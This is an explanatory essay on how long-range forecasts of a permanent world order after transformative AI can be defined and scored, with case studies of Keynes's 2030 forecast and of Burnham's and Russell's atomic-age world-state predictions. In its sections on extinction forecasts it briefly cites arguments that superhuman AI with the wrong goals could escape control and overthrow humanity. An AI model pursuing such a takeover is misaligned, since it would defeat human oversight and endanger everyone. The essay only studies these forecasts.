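# Long-run forecasts of a settled order after transformative AI, and how they are tested

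## What a settled order is, and how a long-range forecast is scored

A settled order is a political, economic or social arrangement that a forecaster predicts will last indefinitely once the world reaches it. People made such predictions long before AI, about the end of scarcity, the atomic bomb and liberal democracy. More recent forecasters assume that machines will come to do most or all of what people do, and describe the settled order that would follow.

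The descriptions have little in common. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel predict permanent inequality in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They expect that once AI and robots can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the changeover, or to their heirs, unless governments impose a steep worldwide tax on capital. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict human extinction. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a happier outcome in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. He warns that this outcome is not guaranteed and perhaps not even likely.

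### The terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for the funder Open Philanthropy, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Most readers took this to mean something much smaller, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

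Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Writers differ on the exact threshold for AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat AGI as a family of related concepts and settle on systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive test batteries psychologists use on people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also consider cost, requiring AI to do every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human.

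These differences matter because two forecasters can look seven decades apart when they have answered different questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to install the machines, was 2116.

A singleton is one form that a settled order might take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this use of the word. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) applies it to any world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off every threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. That agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone has adopted. A world government would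 not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", but the definition does not require permanence.

The most common term in this literature is lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out before that time and much less afterward, meaning that far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. Their examples include human extinction and a burst of space settlement in many directions at once, after which nobody could ever coordinate all of civilization again. They worry most about global value lock-in, where all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

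MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state that society cannot leave. In some of the central cases, the people in power could change course but never do. Lock-in also doesn't require society to stay the same. Whether the United States or China ends up dominating the world after superintelligence might matter for the whole of the future, even if either regime later changed beyond recognition. MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. Path-dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

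The world could go through a lock-in without arriving at a settled order. Even human extinction would not completely settle what happens afterwards. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation.

### Feasible, conditional, probable

Writers on the long run make three kinds of claim about an order: that people could build it, that it follows if some assumption comes true, and that it will probably come about. Readers often confuse these claims. Writers have made all three about the singleton, and different evidence would count against each.

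A feasibility claim is about whether an outcome is possible, and gives no probability that it will occur. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument relies on one such claim, that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. Centuries without a world government do not refute this, because most of the world may never have wanted one. A demonstration that such a government must fail even with massive support, for example because no centre can keep control over so large a territory, would refute it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman state that their claims are mostly "about feasibility as opposed to likelihood". Setting alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible. This probability is about whether such a society could be created, and leaves open whether anyone will create one.

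A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if an assumption holds. Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. The corresponding forecast is that if one agency gains such a lead, a singleton will follow. A case in which an agency had the lead and its rivals caught up anyway would count against the forecast. If no agency ever gets the lead, the forecast can't be scored. Trammell and Patel's prediction is also conditional, since they make no claim about when AGI will arrive and explore only what follows if it makes capital a full substitute for labour. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is conditional too, and they chose the "if" in their title deliberately. If superhuman AI is never built, their forecast will be untested rather than wrong.

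Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is an outright forecast that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He judges it "more likely true than not". Its main support is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and a long reversal of that trend would weaken it. But the hypothesis sets no date, so no amount of waiting could refute it. The nearest thing to a refutation would be for Earth-originating life to scatter irreversibly into space.

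A date alone does not make a forecast possible to score. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This estimate has a deadline and a number, but there is no way to measure in 2100 whether it was right.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find a related split among people who expect AI to transform society. Some hold a "strong" view, that the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini give the example of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was more certain of the outcome than of the technical route to it. Others hold a "weak" view, that the transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The strong view amounts to a conditional forecast without its condition and with the probability raised to 100 per cent.

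Readers can become too confident in a forecast when they confuse one kind of claim with another, such as a claim that an outcome is feasible with a claim that it is likely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, that one coalition then has a 30 per cent chance of dominating the world, and that a dominant coalition has a 50 per cent chance of choosing to freeze its institutions. The chance that all three happen is 12 per cent. An author could defend every step, convince readers that freezing institutions is technically feasible, and leave them far more certain of that outcome than the numbers justify.

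Amodei's "eternal 1991" is a goal with a strategy for reaching it, so it doesn't fit any of the three well. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI structurally favours democracy, so it would be unfair to mark "eternal 1991" as a failed forecast if democracies lost ground.

### Keeping score

Before anyone can score a forecast, the parties have to agree on its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether it came true. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes a clairvoyance test for these rules. They pass if someone who could see the future would be able to answer the forecasting question without asking what its words mean.

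Many serious forecasts fail this test. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, but Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the impact need not have appeared by then, as long as it is more or less locked in. Someone who could see every event of 2036 would still have to ask what "more or less locked in" means.

Given clear criteria, the commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Call the stated probability *f*, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is then

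(*f* − *x*)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who puts 90 per cent on an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 each time, whatever happens. An average above 0.25 is therefore worse than professing total ignorance.

Squaring the error gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely, and says so, can expect an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they claimed certainty to sound bold, they could expect an average penalty of 0.30.

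A single score proves very little, since even a perfectly judged 90 per cent forecast scores 0.81 one time in ten. A long run of forecasts can show calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events they give a 90 per cent chance will happen.

However, anyone can be well calibrated by quoting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen in comparable cases. Imagine ten countries, two of which will change their borders. One forecaster knows only the overall rate and says 20 per cent for all ten. Another says 50 per cent for four countries, including the two that do change, and zero for the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared error of 0.16 and the second 0.10, where lower is better. The second does better by identifying which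 countries are more likely to change. If a scoring exercise does not compare forecasters with the base rate, good scores on easy questions can look like skill.

The base rate depends on which cases count as comparable. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a researcher can shrink the base rate of nuclear proliferation by including Iceland and Fiji. Choosing comparable cases is much harder for a settled order after AI. If they are past regimes that were meant to last for ever, the base rate of success is very low. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, but they do not think past instability is strong evidence about a world with AGI. MacAskill illustrates the point with a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest with the ball in one slot.

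The comparison to a roulette wheel is partly fair, because past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. But a roulette wheel stops because of friction, and anyone who predicts a settled order has to explain what would play that role in history. MacAskill mostly suggests technologies that would remove old causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers. Counting fallen regimes is not enough to tell whether these technologies would work, which also requires examining how they would prevent change.

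### Permanence is a claim about every year

Suppose an order has the same chance *f* of breaking down in each year, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance that it breaks down at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the formula with nuclear war. A risk of 1 per cent a year becomes 63.4 per cent over a century, because the chance of getting through all hundred years without a war is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6 per cent. People tend to get this wrong either by adding the yearly risks, which gives 100 per cent, or by averaging them, which gives 1 per cent for the whole century.

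The forecast "this order will last" is therefore a claim about every year it covers. The next table gives the chance that an order survives, calculated from the formula.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

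The formula can also be solved for the yearly risk that a confident forecast implies. To be 90 per cent sure that an order will last a century, a forecaster must believe that its chance of collapse in any one year is about 1 in 950. For a million years, the figure is about 1 in 9.5 million. These figures cover every cause of collapse, including wars, coups, plagues, succession crises and unforeseen inventions.

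Believers in settled orders have a good reply, which is that the yearly risk of breakdown need not stay constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and then shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total chance of breakdown over all future time is only about 18 per cent. An order can therefore last indefinitely without a tiny risk at the start, provided the risk falls towards zero fast enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest something similar when they say that a dominant power could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. They also argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, it will almost certainly fall into one eventually. That works only if the state is close to inescapable, so the argument still depends on the yearly risk of breakdown.

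An institution's chance of lasting also depends on how uncertain we are about the yearly risk of its ending. By a "very stable" institution, the same three authors mean one to which an extremely well-informed observer, having watched millions of civilisations like ours, would give a high chance of lasting very long. An ordinary forecaster can say that an institution is 50 per cent likely to be very stable. If the forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 1 per cent, the institution has about a 68 per cent chance of surviving a century and still a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million years. Averaging the two rates first, to half a per cent, would have made the million-year figure practically nil. A good deal of disagreement about very long futures may come from differences in how likely each side thinks it is that the risk is almost exactly zero.

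The Brier score barely distinguishes between these positions. Suppose an order stands for 99 years and falls in the hundredth. A forecaster who gave a zero probability of its falling every year averages 0.0100, and a rival who gave 1 per cent every year averages 0.0099, although the first implied that the order would certainly survive the century and the second that it probably would not. The logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues use as a supplement, does separate them. It penalises a forecast probability *f* by −ln(*f*) when the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) when it does not, so the first forecaster's penalty is infinite, while the rival's averages about 0.06.

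### When nobody can wait for the answer

All of this requires an outcome. Sarma and colleagues report that even the forecasting of AGI's arrival lacks resolved forecasts against which to check calibration, though AGI's arrival could one day resolve those forecasts. A forecast that an order will last for ever can only resolve as false, because however long the order has lasted, it could still fail later. The most informative dates for testing such a forecast lie far beyond the forecaster's lifetime.

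Researchers therefore use indirect tests instead of waiting for the outcome. They can score older forecasts of the same type whose dates have passed, on the assumption that people today err in similar ways. They can also score forecasts of dated intermediate steps, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on such milestones. They can test the assumptions behind a forecast. For example, a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction forecast to three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI's goals match human intentions, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Researchers can also compare forecasters with one another, for instance by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will forecast,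 though two groups can agree closely and both be wrong.

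## Keynes's 1930 forecast of life in 2030

In June 1930, as the Great Depression set in, the British economist John Maynard Keynes gave a lecture in Madrid, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), about economic life a hundred years later. Keynes thought the slump was temporary and hid a much larger change. He estimated that the ordinary standard of living had at most doubled in the four thousand or so years before 1700, and that science and compound interest had since raised it roughly fourfold in Europe and the United States. If this went on, people would solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, and would then face the permanent problem of how to use their freedom.

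Keynes predicted a settled order, which he called "economic bliss". His forecast is unusually easy to test because he gave numbers and a date, which is now less than four years away.

### What Keynes predicted

Keynes's firmest prediction was that the standard of life in "progressive countries", meaning roughly Europe and North America, would be four to eight times as high in 2030 as in 1930.

Keynes then used his income forecast to predict how people would live. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energies to other things. He thought little work would remain and that society would have to share it out, in three-hour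 shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most people would be unhappy with nothing to do.

Keynes also expected people to come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". But he thought this would happen only after "at least another hundred years", during which avarice would still be useful, so greed in the 2020s doesn't yet count against his forecast.

Keynes thought the economic problem could be solved within a century, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". The pace would depend on controlling population, avoiding war and civil conflict, leaving scientific matters to science, and saving enough, though he thought saving would take care of itself if the other three went well.

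Keynes's two main assumptions failed. The Second World War began nine years after the lecture. World population rose from 1.5 billion to more than 6 billion in under a century, as Leonardo Becchetti notes in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection in which sixteen economists assess the essay. But Keynes stated his income prediction without these assumptions, so it can still be scored.

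### The score on income

If income grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, then after a century it has multiplied by

(1 + *g*)^100

Keynes's range of four to eight times over a century corresponds to growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, with 2 per cent giving 7.2 times. The range is fairly narrow, since 1 per cent growth would have given only 2.7 times and 3 per cent more than 19 times.

Britain is comfortably inside Keynes's range. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British income per head in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, and consumption per head, arguably closer to a "standard of life", at 4.7 times. Joining Crafts's income figures at 1961 to the World Bank series in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United Kingdom* (2025) gives about 5.8 times the 1931 level in 2024. Income per head that year was about 1 per cent lower than in 2022, but it would have to fall by roughly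 30 per cent, or rise by nearly 40 per cent, to leave the range by 2030. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo found in 2008 that US income had already grown about four- to fivefold since 1930.

Keynes's success is more impressive because, as Lee Ohanian points out, he had no proper theory of growth to work with, and British income per head in 1930 was more than 20 per cent below where a 1.4 per cent annual trend from 1913 would have put it. But the bottom of Keynes's range is that same 1.4 per cent, so much of his success lay in believing that the old trend would resume when many people around him did not.

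Keynes was also somewhat lucky. He supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency by a little over 1 per cent. Robert Solow, who helped found modern growth theory, objects that capital probably could not have grown that fast for a century with so little technical progress, even if people had invested everything they produced. Technology improved faster than Keynes assumed, which made up for the error. Ohanian adds that Keynes thought the depressions of his time were temporary. Ohanian himself blames them on bad government policies and thinks growth returned because governments later dropped those policies.

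### The score on hours

Fifteen hours a week comes to 780 hours a year. Keynes was writing about men's work, and Crafts gives this record for British men:

| Year | Hours worked per year | Income per head (1931 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 1951 | 2,333 | 143 |
| 1971 | 2,157 | 247 |
| 1991 | 2,044 | 377 |
| 2011 | 1,840 | 515 |

By 2011, four-fifths of the way through Keynes's century, working hours had fallen by about a quarter, but his forecast required a fall of more than two-thirds. Even if income had reached the top of his range, hours would have had to fall by about 32 per cent each time income doubled. In Britain they fell by about 12 per cent per doubling. At that rate, income would have to reach some 500 times its 1931 level before British men worked a fifteen-hour week.

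The forecast did worse in the United States. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) used labour surveys from 160 countries and found that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, average about 30 hours of work a week, almost exactly as in 1900. Men's hours fell, but more women took paid jobs, and the two changes cancelled out. Gethin and Saez found similar stability in western Europe. German workers, whose hours are among the shortest in the rich world, still averaged 27.6 hours a week in 2005, according to Richard Freeman.

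Keynes's forecast looks better over a longer period. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) summarises a study which found that working hours worldwide fell by 34 per cent between 1800 and 2025, from about 3,200 a year to about 2,100. The researchers estimate that people took 35 to 40 per cent of the gains in productivity as shorter hours, and conclude that Keynes was broadly right about the direction. This conflicts less with Gethin and Saez than it appears to, because the 2,100 figure is for people with jobs, and average hours per job can fall while the share of adults with jobs rises.

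### What is still open until 2030

Keynes's income forecast will hold unless the economy collapses or booms extraordinarily before 2030, but working hours would have to halve within four years for his forecast of a fifteen-hour week to come true.

Keynes's claim that the economic problem "may be solved, or be at least within sight of solution" is hard to judge at any date. It is close to a claim that the problem can be solved, and that has held up. Joseph Stiglitz calculated around 2008 that dividing world output equally would give everyone about $7,000 a year, enough to end poverty, though about half of humanity was then living on less than two dollars a day. Keynes gave neither a firm date nor a measure for the change he expected in attitudes to money. He expected people to think less about the future, and the fall of Americans' personal saving rate below zero in 2005 seemed to fit, but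 Robert Frank thinks they stopped saving because they were spending more to keep up with others, which is nearly the opposite of what Keynes had in mind.

### Why richer people kept working

Keynes never explained how he got from higher income to fifteen hours. Ohanian tried to reconstruct the step with a modern growth model. In each period a household's well-being is

−(*c* − *c\**)² − *a* · *h*^(1+*b*) / (1 + *b*)

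where *c* is consumption, *h* is hours worked, and *a* and *b* describe how much the household dislikes work. The important term is *c\**, the level of consumption at which it wants nothing more. As *c* gets close to *c\**, another hour's pay buys almost nothing worth having, so the household takes time off instead. Ohanian set the model to match American hours in 1889 and 1929, then let technology improve by 1.75 per cent a year. Hours fell by 54 per cent by 2029, which is not far from Keynes's two-thirds.

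Keynes's conclusion follows fairly well if people can reach a point where they have enough. In the model, hours should have fallen 40 per cent by 2006, but actual American hours did not fall nearly that much. The discrepancy probably comes from *c\**.

Economists more often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich the household already is. Well-being is then ln(*c*) minus a term for the burden of working. If the household works *h* hours at wage *w* and lives on its earnings, then *c* = *w* × *h*, and ln(*c*) = ln(*w*) + ln(*h*). The choice of hours doesn't affect the wage term, so a pay rise leaves hours unchanged. Higher pay makes people rich enough to want more leisure (the income effect), but it also increases the earnings they lose with each hour of leisure (the substitution effect), and the two effects cancel out. Becker and Rayo think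 this is a decent first approximation to what has happened since 1960.

Keynes may have missed this because he treated the wealthy of his day as an "advance guard" for everyone else. English gentlemen lived off property, so they had the income effect without the substitution effect: an idle afternoon cost them no wages. People who get rich by earning give up pay when they take time off.

Keynes's relative needs partly explain why wants might have no ceiling, but he set them aside as a desire to feel superior. Frank argues that comparison matters far more widely. Someone who buys a quiet, well-made car may not care what the neighbours drive, but their idea of "quiet" and "well-made" comes from the other cars around. A five-year-old Saab would have amazed anyone in 1935. Schools are a harder case, because half of all children must attend schools in the bottom half however much their parents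 spend on houses near the good ones. Becker and Rayo add that people get used to what they have, and that inventors keep producing things Keynes's generation couldn't have wanted, such as televisions, computers and new medical treatments.

Unequal gains are another explanation. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Freeman stresses incentives: where pay varies a great deal, an extra hour at work can bring a large reward through promotion, and countries with more inequality do tend to work longer. He notes that in the United States the highly paid now work more than the poorly paid, reversing the old pattern. In Britain, Crafts finds the same reversal between men with more and less education from 1974 to 2014. But inequality can't be the whole story. The fall in hours had already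 slowed sharply after the Second World War, particularly in the United States, at a time when ordinary Americans' living standards were rising fast. (Solow raises a more drastic possibility, that machines might leave human labour with little economic value.)

Some of the economists think Keynes undervalued work. Freeman observes that people meet friends and partners at work, and that unemployment makes people unhappier than low income does. Edmund Phelps argues that people need new problems to solve. Many jobs surely do meet these needs, but Keynes had already allowed for a wish to work by keeping a fifteen-hour week. Evidence that people suffer without a job does not show that they need to work 35 hours a week rather than 20. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) provides better evidence. It estimates that a 37-hour week would make Germans best off,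 taking lost income into account.

### Hours over a whole life

The best defence of Keynes is that leisure should be measured over a lifetime, not by the working week. People now start work later, retire for longer and live longer. Crafts calculated that, at the death and employment rates of the time, a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. The waking time free of paid work that he could expect over the rest of his life rose by 58 per cent between those years.

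Crafts estimated that Keynes would have predicted a rise of 53 per cent on this basis, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement for everyone at 65 and the modest gains in life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw. Men's free time actually rose by more than that.

Crafts's totals also imply that paid work, averaged over every week from age 20 to death, fell from about 43 hours to under 26. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse reports a larger drop, from more than 40 hours a week for someone born in 1930 to roughly 20 for a 20-year-old university student today.

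This correction is valid, but it supports Keynes's forecast less than the averages suggest. A man's lifetime hours of paid work fell by only 25 per cent, about as much as yearly hours did. Most of the extra free time came from living longer, and some of it went on housework, which men do more of now that more women have jobs. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, whereas Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected about 57 per cent, though the 1931 figure for housework is an educated guess. The calculation also leaves out women, whose paid hours have risen.

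Long retirements may help to explain the long working week, because men had to save for them. A man reaching 65 in 2011 could expect to live 1.6 times as many further years as a man reaching 65 in 1931. Keynes pictured people in the prime of life with most of the week to themselves, but British men got much of their additional leisure after 65.

### What income leaves undecided

Gethin and Saez go further than most of Keynes's critics, finding that a country's income no longer predicts how much its young and old people work once they account for schooling and pensions. For adults in between, the link between high taxes and short hours disappears once they account for labour regulation and the spread of formal employment. The WID.world study likewise attributes much of the decline in hours to trade unions and workers' parties.

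Even an accurate forecast of productivity leaves open how much people will work, as France and the United States show. In 1970 people in the two countries worked about the same amount. Over the next thirty years output per hour rose by 83 per cent in France and 38 per cent in the United States, according to Fabrizio Zilibotti, and by 2000 Americans were working about 40 per cent more than the French. The French took far more of their gains as time off. Economists still disagree about whether taxes, tastes or labour laws contributed most to the difference, and a perfect productivity forecast made in 1970 would not have settled the matter. Similarly, Keynes correctly forecast in 1930 the means people would have, but he could not work out from that how they would live.

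## The atomic bomb and the forecast of a world state, 1941–1951

In the decade after 1941, several writers tried to predict how the world would be governed by looking at industry and weapons, rather than at income and ways of life as Keynes had. These writers asked how many independent great powers could exist once war depended on huge factories and, later, atomic bombs. The American political theorist James Burnham answered three in 1941 and one in 1947. From August 1945, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought humanity needed new global structures to survive, and he soon narrowed the choice to a single world government or ruin. The novelist George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), expected two or three super-states in a lasting armed stand-off.

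### Burnham and whoever was winning

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham argued that capitalism was dying and that socialism would not replace it. Power would pass to managers, meaning the executives, technicians, officials and soldiers who actually ran things. Small countries would disappear into a few super-states built around the main industrial regions of North America, Europe and East Asia. The super-states would fight over the rest of the world but probably could not conquer one another.

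Burnham expected Germany to hold Europe and Japan to hold East Asia, but by the end of 1945 both had surrendered and were under occupation. Orwell at first called this a miscalculation that left the main argument intact, since three great empires seemed to be forming anyway, with Russia in Germany's place and China, eventually, in Japan's. This was generous to Burnham, because if any power can stand in for any other, the forecast is reduced to the claim that a few big states will dominate. That claim added little in 1941, since by Orwell's own count only five states could wage large-scale war in 1939.

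Orwell was harsher a few months later, in "Second Thoughts on James Burnham" (1946). He went through Burnham's predictions in order and found that each one continued the trend of the moment. While Germany was winning, Burnham predicted a German victory. By the winter of 1944–45, with the Red Army advancing, he was describing Stalin as a conqueror on course to dominate Eurasia. Orwell blamed the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible.

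Orwell's diagnosis of Burnham's motives is hard to check, but Burnham's error is clear without it. He assumed that whoever was ahead would stay ahead. That assumption works fairly well over a few months, because most things change little in that time. Over decades it fails at every turning point, and a forecaster of a settled order has to get the turning points right. Burnham also changed his expected winner while keeping the same theory of managers, so he can't have derived the winner from the theory.

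In 1947 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Burnham (1947), in *The Struggle for the World*, argued that a global economy, a collapsing international order and atomic weapons had together made a world federation essential to prevent total war. His ideal was a free union of equals, but he thought even a genuine world government was not yet possible. He saw only two real alternatives: communist conquest of the whole world, or a democratic world order led by the United States and backed by atomic weapons.

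In six years Burnham went from predicting three super-states that could not conquer one another to arguing that the world must have a single leader, either communist or American. Neither happened. Communists never conquered the world, and the American-led alliance soon faced a rival with its own atomic bombs.

### Russell's three outcomes

The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), subtitled "One World or None", appeared twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Russell turned this slogan into a forecast with a deadline. In *Der Weg zum Weltstaat*, Russell (1948) listed three possible outcomes by the end of the twentieth century, and he repeated the list in English in "The Future of Man" (*The Atlantic Monthly*, March 1951): the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on the planet; a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population; and the unification of the world under a single government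 with a monopoly of all the major weapons. He qualified the forecast with "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" and did not claim to know which outcome was most likely.

Russell had earned some authority on the subject. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) lists the technical predictions he made to the House of Lords in November 1945: atomic weapons would soon become cheaper and more destructive, a fusion bomb would follow somewhat later, and the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb within a few years. All of these predictions came true. General Leslie Groves had predicted that the Soviets would not have the bomb before 1965, if ever. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer thought the fusion bomb would need decades of research, but the United States tested a fusion device in 1952.

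Russell's political forecast rested on a longer chain of reasoning, which he set out in pieces between 1945 and 1951:

1. Atomic weapons will make any major war ruinous for all sides.
2. Treaties can't keep these weapons out of a war. Inspectors might prevent states from making bombs in peacetime, but states at war would make them anyway.
3. Independent great powers sooner or later go to war with one another.
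4. A world of several great powers will therefore end in ruin unless a single government takes control of all the major weapons first.
5. One or the other will happen before the century ends.

In his case against treaties, reported in The Spectator (1947), Russell dismissed conference resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile and insisted that only a world government with a monopoly of weapons could keep the bomb out of a war. He relied on history for his claim that great powers will fight. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a June 1948 article in which Russell pointed to "the earlier history of human folly" and concluded that even if a precarious peace held for a time, war would come "sooner or later".

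Great powers had often gone to war, but if atomic war would be ruinous, that history is weaker evidence that they would do so again. Their governments could hope to win those earlier wars. If no government could hope to win an atomic war, leaders would have a reason for caution that their predecessors lacked. Russell treated the prospect of ruin as a reason for urgency, but gave too little weight to the chance that leaders would also foresee it.

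The deadline also requires a stronger claim than that war will come "sooner or later". Suppose the chance of a ruinous war is the same every year. To be 95 per cent sure of one in the fifty years from 1951 to the end of 2000, a forecaster would have to put that chance at about 5.8 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, which is still alarming, the chance of war over the whole period would be only about 39 per cent.

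### Why rivals might fight anyway

Russell eventually explained why leaders who knew the danger might still fight. In a 1959 book, he compared the Cold War to a game called Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve is disgraced. Lackey found no earlier use of the comparison in the main works on nuclear strategy. Game theorists write the game as a table, ranking each driver's results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with driver A's rank first.

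| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A does best by holding firm if A expects B to swerve, and by swerving if A expects B to hold firm. A driver who believes the other is sensible therefore has a reason to be reckless, so good sense on both sides does not guarantee safety. Russell thought the players might survive a few rounds, but that leaders would eventually dread humiliation more than annihilation. That would swap the 1s and the 2s in the table, making holding firm the best choice for each driver whatever the other did, and they would crash.

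This is a serious argument, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to proving it right. But Lackey notes that Russell's book did not analyze mutual deterrence. By the late 1960s both sides could retaliate even after a surprise attack, largely because they had put missiles on submarines, so neither side could gain by striking first or had to fear that waiting a few more hours in a crisis would leave it disarmed.

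Russell forecast that rival great powers would either fight a ruinous war or give way to one government before the end of the century. Neither had happened by 2000, when there were several nuclear-armed states, no world government, and more people than ever. Russell gave no probability, but if his wording meant 95 per cent, his Brier score was about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. Nobody has tested his premise that an atomic war between great powers would ruin everyone.

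Russell's reservation about something "quite unforeseeable" does not excuse the forecast's failure, because Orwell described a lasting nuclear stand-off in October 1945. The next day, Russell himself published an article suggesting that the United States protect any country willing to join its alliance and forgo atomic bombs. He considered this less desirable than world government but more practical. Perkins credits him with anticipating NATO by four years. Russell assumed that the United States would keep its monopoly for the time being, but he saw that an alliance could make war less likely without abolishing sovereign states. By 1948 he had left this possibility off his list.

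### A monopoly that was not decisive

From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly argued that the West should pursue world government by threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Lackey calls the first version of this proposal a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war. Perkins objects that Russell expected the Soviets to give in, so he did not believe he was recommending a war. In a private letter of May 1948, however, Russell wrote that he did not think the Soviets would yield without a war.

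The figures that Lackey collected suggest that the American monopoly on the bomb was not the decisive advantage that Russell and Burnham supposed. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. An American military study of 1949 concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not cripple the Red Army's ability to move west. Delivery was also unreliable. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks a preventive war would have killed great numbers of Russians and left the Red Army occupying western Europe.

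Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, which was secret. But when a listener asked in November 1948 why he expected a quick victory, he answered that "some people who knew" had told him so. The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly.

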